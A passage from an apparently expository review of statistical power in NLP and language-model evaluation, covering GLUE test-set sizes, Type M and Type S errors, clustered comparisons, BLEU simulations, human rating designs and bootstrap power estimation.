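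This correlation is less reassuring than it looks because it covers pairs of very unequal models. If the differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.99 would still leave errors of about 1.4 points, which is more than many claimed improvements. In a more relevant check, Card and colleagues compared each submission with the best earlier one. On validation data, 19 of 143 submissions improved on it by enough for at least 80% power, and 14 of these 19 (74%) were significantly better on the test data. Only 3 of the other 124 were. With 19 cases, the 74% has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is compatible with 80%. Card and colleagues warn that validation scores can be too high for models tuned heavily on the same data.

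Researchers without access to both models can estimate effect sizes from historical trends. Card and colleagues took 14 papers whose models scored at least as well as BERT, a 2018 language model, on the GLUE leaderboard. They recorded 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement from these papers. They counted a result as a claimed improvement if its number was bold in a table and the text also claimed an improvement. They then fitted two regressions.

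One regression predicts the gain from the task and the previous best accuracy, and explains 69% of the variance. Each extra point of previous accuracy lowers the expected gain by about a quarter of a point. The typical prediction error is 1.3 points, larger than most of the gains predicted for 2020, so a single prediction is only a rough guide. A similar regression for SQuAD 2.0, fitted to 14 improvements on its leaderboard, explains 67% of the variance.

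The other regression predicts the agreement rate, using the test predictions of ten strong models:

agreement = 0.41 + 0.58 × (lower accuracy) − 0.47 × (accuracy difference)

The regression for agreement explains 97% of the variance, so agreement is much easier to predict than gain. The study's repository, *NLP power analysis*, contains the reported gains, but the code for this regression cannot run without GLUE test predictions that Card and colleagues were not allowed to share.

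Researchers without earlier results to draw on can use a default from a 1992 paper by Lachenbruch on clinical trials to estimate the discordant share, the proportion of items that exactly one of the two models gets right. This share is lowest when the new model keeps every correct answer of the old one, so that it equals the gain. It is highest when the models never miss the same item, so that it equals the sum of their error rates. The default is the midpoint of these limits, which equals the old model's error rate. On MRPC, where the best model scored 92.0%, the default gives a discordant share of 8% and a minimum detectable effect of 1.91 points. The lower and upper limits give 0.45 and 2.48 points.

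### Which GLUE test sets were large enough

The table gives the study's main results. The minimum detectable effect uses the agreement regression, and the mean claimed gain is the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best score. The predicted next gain comes from the regression on past gains. The two power columns apply the normal formula to the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

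| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Mean claimed gain | Power at mean claim | Predicted next gain | Power at predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 | 15% | −1.17 | – |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 19% | 0.03 | 5% |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 35% | 0.18 | 8% |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 | > 99% | 1.11 | 72% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 | > 99% | 0.69 | 94% |
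| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 98% | 0.12 | 8% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 | > 99% | 0.34 | 29% |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 | > 99% | 0.08 | about 50% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 | > 99% | 0.53 | 76% |

The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points is 2.80 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.58 points. Squaring this and multiplying by the 1,725 test items gives a discordant share of about 6%, or 100 items. The agreement regression gives the same share for a baseline of 92.0%. With 100 discordant items, the new model needs a lead of 20 items for a significant result. If the true gain equals the mean claimed gain of 0.63 points, the expected lead is 11 items, or 1.09 standard errors, and the power is Φ(1.09 − 1.96), or 19%. Detecting a gain of 0.63 points with 80% power would take about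 11,400 items.

WNLI, a GLUE task that tests what pronouns refer to, has 147 items. The best system in 2020 got about 8 of them wrong, and the minimum detectable effect is also nearly 8 items. To reach that effect, a new model would have had to correct almost all of those mistakes without making new ones.

Whether most of the other test sets have adequate power depends on the effect size assumed. Six of the nine have at least 98% power at the mean claimed gain, but only QNLI exceeds 80% at the predicted next gain. The mean gains include large early ones, such as BERT's, over much weaker baselines, and scores had less room to rise by 2020. The predictions allow for this, so they better indicate what gain a new paper could expect, although an error of 1.3 points is large next to a predicted gain of 0.12.

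In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card and colleagues recommend enlarging MRPC and SST-2 (a film-review sentiment test) or no longer using them to compare models. Their evidence supports this under either choice of effect size.

### The power of claims already published

Card and colleagues also estimated the power of the 57 claimed improvements. For each one, they fitted the regressions to all the other comparisons, predicted the gain and the agreement rate, and calculated power from the predictions. This leave-one-out method is post-hoc because the results were already published, but it doesn't use an improvement's reported gain to predict that gain.

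They found that 46% of the claims had adequate predicted power (at least 80%). By combining each paper's reported gain with the predicted agreement rate, they estimated that about 51% of the claims would have been significant. The table gives these percentages as counts.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted power of 80% or more | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Predicted power below 80% | 8 | 23 | 31 |
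| Total | 29 | 28 | 57 |

If the table used observed power, the cell with five claims would be empty, because an observed power of 80% requires a lead of at least 2.80 standard errors, which is always significant. Those five comparisons were large enough to detect a typical gain, but their results were not significant. The eight significant results with low predicted power had unusually large gains for the task, so those gains are more likely to be exaggerated.

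In a footnote, Card and colleagues advise against observed power, writing that a power calculation based on one experiment's own result "falls into the trap of post-hoc power analysis". Yet in an appendix they report that 36.7% of the claimed gains reached the minimum detectable effect, and they acknowledge that this count treats each observed gain as the true one. They defend the count for readers who care only about the particular test items, since the gain on those items has no sampling error. But for such readers every gain is real, whatever its size, so a power threshold has no use.

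The predicted powers seem too high. They average 70%, so about 40 of the 57 claims should have been significant, but only 29 were. One reason is that each calculation treats the predicted gain as exact, which overstates high powers. In the translation example, averaging over an uncertain gain lowered power from 80% to 71%.

Leaving out one comparison also does not make the prediction for it fully independent, because all the papers used the same test items and many used the same baseline. If that baseline happened to do badly on MRPC's 1,725 items, every gain over it would be too large, including the gains used to predict the one left out.

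### Selected gains

The main weakness of this approach is that the regressions are fitted to published gains, which tend to be too large. The leave-one-out method doesn't correct this, because the other 56 claims went through the same selection for publication.

Part of the selection is visible in the table, where the mean claimed gains cover only papers with a positive gain. If two models were equal on MRPC, their observed difference would still vary with a standard error of 0.58 points, and the positive differences would average 0.46 points. The mean claimed gain on MRPC across eight papers is 0.63 points, with a standard error of 0.23. These claims are therefore not clear evidence that the new models were better at recognising paraphrases.

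On SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues fitted the regression only to significant improvements, although the leaderboard also lists failures. Including the failures would not give the right effect size either, because most submissions scored significantly below the best earlier model. A researcher planning a test needs the typical gain of models that look promising before the test. Validation results can provide this, which is a good reason to prefer them when they are available.

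If the true gains are smaller than the published ones, MRPC, SST-2 and WNLI have even less power than the table shows, so the study's finding that these test sets are too small still holds. For MRPC, a 95% interval for the mean claimed gain runs from about 0.07 to 1.18 points, and power is only 53% even at the upper end. The high power estimates for the other test sets are less reliable. MNLI's power is 98% at a gain of 0.97 points, but would drop to 53% if the true gain were half as large.

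### Type M and Type S errors

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend a calculation for a significant result that may be exaggerated. They call it a design analysis. The researcher assumes a true effect from outside the data, takes the standard error from the study, and imagines repeating the study many times. Besides power, the calculation gives two quantities that describe the significant results among these repetitions:

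- The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction.
- The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of the significant results divided by the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters. Girls made up 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents and 48% of the others', a difference of 8 points (p = 0.015). Other research on birth ratios has found differences of about a point or less in most circumstances, so they assumed a true difference of 1 point, which they considered generous. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of more than 6.5 points could be significant. If the true difference were 1 point, the study would have had 6% power, 19% of significant results would point the wrong way, and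 significant results would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of about 8 on average.

Observed power would have been misleading here. The p-value of 0.015 converts to an observed power of about 68%, which makes the study look fairly sensitive. The design analysis gave a different answer because it used an effect size from the literature.

The table applies the same calculation to MRPC, with the standard error of 0.58 points.

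| Assumed true gain | Where it comes from | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Predicted next gain | 5% | 45 | 44% |
| 0.30 | About half the mean claim | 8% | 4.6 | 8% |
| 0.63 | Mean claimed gain | 19% | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 1.18 | Upper end of its interval | 53% | 1.4 | < 0.1% |
| 1.62 | Minimum detectable effect | 80% | 1.1 | < 0.1% |

If the true gain is 0.63 points, significant results would show an average gain of about 1.45 points. If the true gain is smaller, as the selection of published results suggests, the exaggeration is larger. At a true gain of 0.03 points, a significant result is almost useless even for deciding which model is better. The exaggeration is smaller in an example from Card and colleagues, where the true gain is 2 points and significant results overstate it by an average factor of 1.9 with 500 items and 1.1 with 2,000.

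Gelman and Carlin also caution against assuming the smallest effect that would matter in practice, because the true effect may be smaller. The MRPC test set, for example, has 80% power to detect a gain of 1.62 points, but typical gains are less than half as large. That power therefore doesn't make a significant result trustworthy, even for a researcher who cares only about gains of 1.62 points. The smallest gain of interest is the right input for deciding how many items to collect, but not for judging a surprising result, which requires a realistic gain.

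Some statisticians doubt that these error rates are worth calculating. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, summarises a preprint which argues that Type S errors are conceptually incoherent and that their rate is the same as the ordinary false-positive rate of a one-sided test. To teach people about exaggeration, Lakens would rather use the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that can be significant. On MRPC that is 1.13 points, 1.8 times the mean claimed gain, and calculating it requires no assumption about the true gain. In a reply under the post, Gelman still recommends using Type M and Type S errors regularly, but adds that he seldom calculates them for his own studies because he rarely selects results by significance.

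For a benchmark, the critical effect size gives most of the same information as the exaggeration ratio with less work. The exaggeration ratio also estimates how much a published gain should shrink, but the table shows that this estimate depends heavily on the assumed gain.

### Paired and clustered comparisons since 2024

More recent work on language models has concentrated on the standard error, which researchers can estimate from their data, and has mostly left readers to choose the effect size. Miller's sample-size formula requires the smallest difference to detect and three variances. One measures how much the gap between the models changes from question to question, and the other two measure how much each model's answers vary on repeated attempts at the same question.

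When both models give one right-or-wrong answer to each question, the three variances add up to almost exactly the discordant share. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the total is 0.44, so the models disagree on about 44% of the questions. Three-quarters of that total comes from randomness in the answers, which is why ten answers per question reduced the minimum detectable effect so much. An agreement rate alone, as in the GLUE study, is not enough to tell whether repeated answers would help.

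Miller also adjusts for related questions. The 2,500 questions in MGSM are 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The adjustment multiplied the standard error of one model's score by 1.88. If the same factor applied to the difference between two models, the minimum detectable effect would rise by 88%, and the 2,500 questions would give only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the factor was only 1.10.

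The Python library *evalci*, published in July 2026, combines paired tests, clustered intervals and power calculations. Its default power calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. On MRPC, an unpaired test has a minimum detectable effect of 2.40 points, compared with 1.62 for a paired test, so it needs more than twice as many items to detect the same effect. Users can instead run a simulation and set the share of items whose difficulty is common to both models. The paper describes this setting as a simplification, and users must find a value for it.

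The library's example reanalyses nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models are not significant. One is the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only overall accuracies were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired, which gives a standard error of 0.37 points. In a paired analysis with Lachenbruch's default, about 10% of the questions would be discordant and the standard error would be 0.27 points. The gap would then be 2.9 standard errors and probably remain significant after the correction. The paper therefore calls its count of three an upper bound.

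*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses individual answers to compare six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, 5 differed significantly in paired tests, and 3 still did after correction for multiple comparisons.

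The study doesn't report a minimum detectable effect, but we can calculate one from its paired standard errors, which are between 1.13 and 1.40 points. Multiplying these by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.2 to 3.9 points, depending on the pair. With the strictest correction for 15 comparisons, the multiplier is 3.78 and the range is 4.3 to 5.3 points. Neighbouring models in the ranking differed by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, so a true gap of that size would usually have gone undetected.

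The standard errors also imply that the models disagreed on 19% to 29% of the questions, compared with 6% on MRPC. This is why 1,497 questions gave a much larger minimum detectable effect than MRPC's 1,725 items. The predictions for all 12,032 questions were public, and using all of them would have reduced the minimum detectable effect to between 1.1 and 1.4 points.

Comparing each observed gap with its minimum detectable effect would reintroduce observed power. The three of the 15 gaps that exceed their minimum detectable effect are the three with p-values below 0.005. Kotawala's main measure, the resolution ratio, also depends on observed power, because it divides the number of questions in the benchmark by the number that would give 80% power at the observed gap. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio contains no information beyond the p-value, but defends it as an easier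 way to describe a benchmark's limits.

Kotawala's clustering analysis does add information. Of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on the full MMLU-Pro, four fall short of the target when the questions are treated as independent, and six do after an adjustment for the benchmark's 14 subjects. For one pair, 432 independent questions would be enough to detect the 6.6-point gap. But that gap comes mostly from particular subjects, so the adjustment raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

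Mandujano Reyes's statistical model includes subjects too, but each subject's effect is the same for all the models, so it cancels out when two models are compared. The figure of 3.2 to 3.9 points is therefore based on the assumption that the gap between two models doesn't depend on the subject. That is reasonable for a conclusion about these 14 subjects in these proportions, but a claim about knowledge in general would need a larger figure.

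Researchers can also publish the minimum detectable effect before running a comparison. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes this for tests of quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory, and argues that such tests are routinely underpowered. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, prints the calculation next to its leaderboard. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average. At a 1% significance level, the minimum detectable effect is 3.6 points, which is larger than the widest gap among the five, 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points. The benchmark therefore does not rank systems by language.

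## Simulations fitted to translation scores and human ratings

In the accuracy study, two numbers were enough to simulate a comparison because each model gets each item either right or wrong. Translation scores and human ratings vary in more complicated ways, and no textbook distribution fits them well. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues built a simulation for each. They estimated the noise from existing data and chose how large a difference between the systems to simulate.

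### Testing a difference in BLEU

BLEU scores a translation by the words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. The score is calculated from the total matches over the whole test set, not by averaging sentence scores, so researchers have no per-sentence differences to put into a t test.

Researchers can use a randomisation test to check whether the difference in BLEU between two translation systems is significant. If the systems are equally good, it should not matter which of them produced which translation. The test swaps the two systems' outputs for each sentence with a probability of one half, then recalculates the difference in BLEU. Repeating this thousands of times shows the differences that chance alone would produce. The real difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more extreme than 95% of them.

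Researchers need many test sets to estimate power, but developers have already trained their systems on most of the translated text that could supply these test sets. Card and colleagues therefore generate only the numbers that the randomisation test needs.

Let Δ be the new system's BLEU minus the old system's. Swapping the two systems' outputs for one sentence changes Δ by a small amount, called that sentence's swap effect. The effect is negative if the new system translated the sentence better. Swap effects are not strictly independent, because BLEU pools its counts across sentences. But in tests on real systems, the sum of the separate effects for a group of sentences was very close to the change from swapping the whole group at once. Swapping every sentence turns Δ into −Δ, so all the effects add up to about −2Δ.

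### A distribution for the swap effects

Many sentences have a swap effect of exactly zero, for example when both systems give the same translation. Card and colleagues write P0 for the share of such sentences. They found that the other effects roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric like the normal distribution but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its centre μ and scale b are

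μ = −2Δ / (n(1 − P0)) and b = b0/n

where n is the number of sentences. The formula for μ makes the effects add up to −2Δ on average. The scale shrinks as n grows because each sentence matters less in a larger test set, and b0 is the part that does not depend on n.

They fitted P0 and b0 to four pairs of English–German systems, using WMT test sets from 2016 to 2019. The years in the first column refer to the training data. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the power of a 2,000-sentence test to detect a one-point gap if the new pair is as noisy as the fitted one.

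| Systems | Test set | BLEU gap | P0 | b0 | Power for a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 2019, Transformer 2018 | 2019 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 23.7 | 84% |
| Transformer 2018, Transformer 2016 | 2018 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 29.4 | 62% |
| Transformer 2016, convolutional 2017 | 2017 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 22.5 | 85% |
| Transformer 2016, convolutional 2014 | 2016 | 7.6 | 0.10 | 27.6 | 68% |

Each simulated test set consists of n draws from this distribution. The observed difference is minus half the sum of the draws, and the program tests it by summing random subsets of them. With P0 and b0 at their average values of 0.125 and 25.8, a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a gap of one BLEU point.

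The normal formula gives the same answer. A Laplace distribution has a variance of 2b², so the observed difference has a standard error of

SE ≈ ½ × b0 × √(2(1 − P0)/n) = ½ × 25.8 × √(1.75/2,000) = 0.38 points

and the power is Φ(1/0.38 − 1.96), or 75%. A gap of half a point would have only 26% power. Reaching 80% would take about 2,300 sentences for a one-point gap and 9,100 for half a point.

The four fits give powers from 62% to 85%, so the average of 75% is only a rough guide for a new pair. The fitted pairs also come from different generations of systems. Two versions of the same system would agree on more sentences, which would raise P0. If P0 were 0.5 and b0 stayed the same, the power would be 93%. Researchers who have both systems' outputs can fit P0 and b0 to their own pair. As with the variances in a mixed model, fitting them does not turn the result into observed power.

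The simulation calculates μ from whichever Δ the user enters, not from the four observed gaps. One BLEU point is a convenient round value for Δ rather than an estimate of how much new systems usually gain.

The draws are also independent, so the standard error of 0.38 is too small if a system does consistently better on some documents than on others. Swapping entire documents in the randomisation test would allow for this but leave far fewer units to swap.

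Card and colleagues suggest the same test for F1, which also isn't an average over items. F1 combines the share of a system's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The simulation requires assumptions about how often each true label occurs and, for each label, how often both models, only one or neither predicts it. These are many more assumptions than accuracy requires, so they recommend checking how much the power changes when the assumptions do.

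### Translation evaluation in 2026

BLEU matters less than it did in 2020. The official ranking at WMT, the annual translation competition, comes from human evaluation. In 2025 the organisers released automatic scores before the human results, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that these may favour systems that generate several translations and pick one with an automatic quality estimate. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned no preliminary automatic ranking and, for many language pairs, no human reference translations, which BLEU requires.

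Newer automatic metrics also have problems. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on its translation model, reports that learned metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer agreed well with human ratings. The developers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge instead.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for all but two language pairs. They mark minor and major errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that shows translations from several systems side by side. Annotators took 54 seconds per segment with three translations at once, compared with 78 seconds with one at a time.

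Human scores are noisy. In the three-at-once version, two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 points on average. If these disagreements were independent and normally distributed, then with one rating for each of the study's 97 segments, the gap between two systems would have a standard error of about 2.2 points and the minimum detectable effect would be about 6 points. The top five of the study's ten translators, one of them human, were within 5.1 points of each other.

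*In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation for WMT 2026 was much larger, with 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. However, only 19% of segment-system pairs had more than one rating, and researchers need repeated ratings to separate disagreement between raters from real differences between translations.

### How researchers ran rating studies in 2019

Card and colleagues searched the main session of EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, for papers containing the phrase "human eval". They found 117, of which 86 compared models by human evaluation. Those 86 papers contained 97 experiments. In 51 of them, people rated each output on a Likert scale, for example from 1 to 5. In another 38, people compared outputs directly.

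The Likert experiments included 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline, from 41 papers. All ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers had tested 100 items or fewer in 69% of cases and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design collected three ratings per item.

Many papers left out what a reader would need to calculate power. They did not give the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments or the number of raters for 28%. Only 24% of the 97 experiments included a significance test, while 63% marked the best result in bold or with a star. One paper in the survey reported a power analysis, but it did not compare a model with a baseline.

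The reported gains varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on the 0–1 scale. Smaller studies tended to report slightly larger gains, which can be a sign of selective publication, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.32). Card and colleagues simulated true differences between 0.05 and 0.2 rather than taking an effect size from these gains. A difference of 0.2 is 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

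### Raters, items and seven parameters

A rater may give higher scores to everything, which doesn't affect the comparison if both models' scores rise equally. A rater may also care more about grammar and so prefer one model by a wider margin than other raters do. Items differ in the same two ways, since some are easier for both models and some suit one model better.

Card and colleagues described human ratings with a mixed model that has seven parameters: the average baseline rating, the average gap between the models, and five standard deviations. They estimated the standard deviations from six large collections of ratings, then chose a typical low-variance setting and a typical high-variance setting. Most of the collections were closer to the high-variance setting.

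| Standard deviation | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' general generosity | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Raters' preference for one model | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Items' general difficulty | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Items' suitability for one model | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Remaining noise in each rating | 0.16 | 0.26 |

For each design and gap, they simulated 200 experiments, fitted a mixed model to each, and counted the significant results in the right direction. With 200 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In the high-variance setting, three raters who each scored 100 items gave adequate power only when the true gap was about 0.2 or more. In the low-variance setting, detecting a gap of 0.05 with adequate power required ten or more ratings per item.

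We can check the threshold by hand. If every rater scores both models on every item, generosity and difficulty cancel out. With m raters and n items, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(σ_r²/m + σ_i²/n + 2σ_e²/(mn))

where σ_r is the spread of the raters' preferences, σ_i the spread of the items' suitability, and σ_e the remaining noise. Three raters and 100 items in the high-variance setting give √(0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300), or 0.068. Multiplying by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.19. The table applies the same formula to other designs.

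| Raters | Items | Minimum detectable effect, low variance | Minimum detectable effect, high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In the high-variance setting with three raters and 100 items, 86% of the error comes from the raters' preferences, and adding items does not reduce that part. Using five times as many items lowers the minimum detectable effect only from 0.19 to 0.18, while using ten raters lowers it to 0.11. Even 0.11 is large compared with the fitted model effects in the six collections. Every one listed in the paper is within 0.06 of the overall average, so few pairs of models would be 0.2 apart.

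The simulation makes two simplifications, one that overstates the minimum detectable effect and one that understates it. The first is to treat three ratings per item as three people who each rate every item. In crowdsourced studies, each person usually rates a small share of the items. If 24 people shared the same 600 ratings, their individual preferences would largely average out, and the high-variance minimum detectable effect would be about 0.10 instead of 0.19.

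Second, it counts a result as significant when the t statistic is above 1.96. That threshold suits large samples, but three raters are too few to estimate well how much raters differ. With no true gap, the t statistic would be more than 1.96 from zero nearly 20% of the time instead of 5%. A test that allowed for the small number of raters would need a t of about 4, and its power for a gap of 0.2 would be roughly 40% instead of 83%. Rerunning the simulation with a true gap of zero, the check described earlier for Monte Carlo power, would reveal this problem.

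Evidence from summarisation also shows that small gaps are hard to detect. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) analyses the power of human ratings, grouping pairs of systems by their difference in ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap. Pairs with similar ROUGE scores seldom reached high power. Because ROUGE is separate from the human ratings, the grouping did not depend on the scores being tested.

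### Ratings as ordered categories

*What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) criticises the use of 1.96 and the way Card and colleagues treat ratings as numbers on a continuous scale. Averaging ratings assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, but the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" may be larger or smaller than the one from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent".

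They recommend an ordered probit model, which assumes that raters perceive quality on a continuous scale and report only which category it falls into. A six-point scale has five thresholds between categories. In one of their examples the lowest threshold is at −1.8, so if perceived quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, raters choose the lowest category Φ(−1.8), or 3.6%, of the time. A system with a mean 0.46 higher would get that rating 1.2% of the time. The model estimates both the thresholds and the difference between the systems from the data.

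To compare the two approaches, Howcroft and Rieser fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings of generated text, including four of the datasets that Card and colleagues had used. They took the thresholds and variances from these fits and chose the effects themselves, from a quarter of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance, which corresponds to the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.2. They simulated designs with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per item. Each simulated rater scored only 25 items and never rated the same item from both systems, which is closer to how crowdsourced studies work.

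They simulated 100 experiments for each combination and analysed the same data with both models. The ordinal model had more power in every condition, and the advantage was largest for small effects and noisy ratings. With 50 items it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. When they simulated extremely low variance, the difference almost disappeared.

Howcroft and Rieser also estimated the differences between real systems. For 9 of 12 systems, the difference was below 0.46 on the perceived-quality scale, which is three-quarters of the distance between thresholds. A study with 100 items and three ratings per item would need the ordinal model to reach 80% power for a difference of that size, except when variance was low. They conclude that most human evaluations are too small to detect typical differences.

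The comparison somewhat favours the ordinal model because the simulated ratings follow exactly the process it assumes. Real raters may not use one fixed set of thresholds, and the ordinal model could then reduce the number of items needed by less than half. The smallest simulated effect is a quarter of a threshold, so the simulations do not measure how often either model finds a difference between two equal systems. There is still a good case for ordinal models when a scale has few categories or most ratings fall at one end.

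Howcroft and Rieser also recommend making the ratings less noisy. They used new ratings of some existing texts, in which annotators given training and clearer definitions agreed with each other more than the original annotators had. Better instructions lower the variance, so a study gains power without more raters or items.

### Power as the chance of recovering a ranking

Studies of many systems often aim to rank them rather than test one pair. In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to plan such a study, which compared 24 computer pipelines that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Each participant completed 30 trials. In each trial, they heard part of a recording and two versions played from the generated scores, then chose the version that better matched the recording.

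A Bradley–Terry model combines the listeners' choices into a strength θ for each system. The probability that a listener prefers system i to system j is e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj), so if two systems differ in strength by 0.16, a listener prefers the stronger one with probability 54%.

Wang and colleagues define power as the probability that a study recovers the ranking, rather than the probability of a significant result. A simulated study succeeded if its overall ranking and top five were stable and different ways of combining the choices agreed. The table gives results from 300 simulations of each size.

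| Participants | Judgments | Share of simulated studies that recovered the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 0.763 |
| 60 | 1,800 | 0.870 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.947 |

Their target power was 0.90, so they took 80 participants as the minimum, aimed for 100 in case some responses were poor, and recruited 106. The 95% interval for the power estimate of 0.920 is 0.890 to 0.950. Like the intervals from simr, it reflects only the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations.

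The appendix describes the design and the criterion for success but does not state how far apart the simulated systems were. A ranking is easier to recover when the systems are farther apart, so readers cannot judge whether 0.920 is realistic for these 24 pipelines. The assumed system strengths play the same role as the one-point gap in the BLEU simulation.

High power in this sense also doesn't mean the study could distinguish neighbouring systems. The 3,180 judgments covered 276 pairs, about 11.5 per pair, though the Bradley–Terry model also uses indirect comparisons through other systems. If all the systems were evenly matched, the model would estimate the difference between any two strengths with a standard error of about 0.17. The minimum detectable difference would then be 0.48, which corresponds to raters preferring the stronger system 62% of the time. The estimated strengths ran from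 1.89 to −1.80, so neighbouring systems differed by 0.16 on average. A test of a true difference that small would have about 15% power.

Zouhar and colleagues measure something similar in their translation study without a simulation. They rank the systems on a random subset of the ratings, compare this with the ranking on all the ratings, and average the agreement over subsets from 10% to 90% of the data. With three translations side by side, the average agreement was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. This stability score needs no assumed effect, but the full ranking is itself an estimate. A subset with 90% of the ratings will agree with it closely even if it is wrong, because the two share most of their data.

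## Bootstrap power for two translation systems from WMT 2017

Card and colleagues' BLEU simulation draws its artificial data from a Laplace distribution. The bootstrap instead treats the observed scores as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them with replacement, so some sentences appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The new samples keep the irregular shape of the observed scores.

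Bootstrap tests and bootstrap power estimates are easy to confuse. A bootstrap test resamples one dataset to judge whether the observed difference is significant. Bootstrap power estimation creates many artificial datasets by resampling, runs a test on each and counts the significant results. That test can be a bootstrap test, a t test or any other significance test.

### Adding a known difference to the resamples

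The artificial datasets must contain a true difference of a stated size, δ. In 1988, Collings and Hamilton published a way to create such datasets for the Mann-Whitney test on two independent groups. In one version, which Zhu describes, the program draws both samples from one group's scores, so their true averages are the same, and then adds δ to every value in one sample. It runs the test, repeats the process many times and takes the share of rejections as the power. It then does the same with the other group's scores and averages the two powers, weighted by group size.

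The method is useful for planning because the scores can come from a pilot study. *Determining the appropriate sample size for nonparametric tests for location shift* (Hamilton and Collings, 1991) uses a small pilot experiment to estimate how many observations a full study would need. *Power Estimation for Two-Sample Tests Using Importance and Antithetic Resampling* gets a similar estimate with far less computation by choosing the resamples more efficiently. *An Introduction to the Bootstrap* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1993) includes two sections on bootstrap power calculations in a chapter on whether two versions of a drug are equivalent.

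Unlike the version above, Zhu's algorithm resamples n scores for each system from that system's own results. It then shifts one system's scores by δ, runs the test and counts rejections, and repeats the process for other values of n. Because each system keeps its own scores, any gap between the systems in the original data remains when the program adds δ. Zhu writes that δ can be the observed effect size or another value the user chooses.

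### Ten sentences for 80% power

Zhu applied the algorithm to two anonymous online systems, A and B, from the Czech–English news task of the WMT 2017 translation competition. The test set has 3,005 sentences from 113 news articles. Zhu scored each translated sentence with BLEU, but warned that sentence-level BLEU is a poor measure of translation quality and serves only as an illustration.

System A averaged 0.249 and system B 0.263, a gap of 0.014 in B's favour. Zhu ran one-sided tests of whether B was better. A paired t test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a sign test and a bootstrap test that resampled whole articles all gave p-values below 0.001. The competition's human evaluation also found A significantly worse. Cohen's d was 0.099, which Zhu called negligible.

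For the power curves, Zhu resampled the sentences, added 0.099 to every score from system B and ran the four tests. All four reached a power of 0.8 with about ten sentences. Zhu called this jump "bizarre" and suggested two possible causes. Sentence-level BLEU works badly on short sentences and can produce tied scores, which cause trouble for rank-based tests. Or the systems might differ so much that a few sentences are enough to show it. Zhu concluded that the competition's test set was far larger than necessary.

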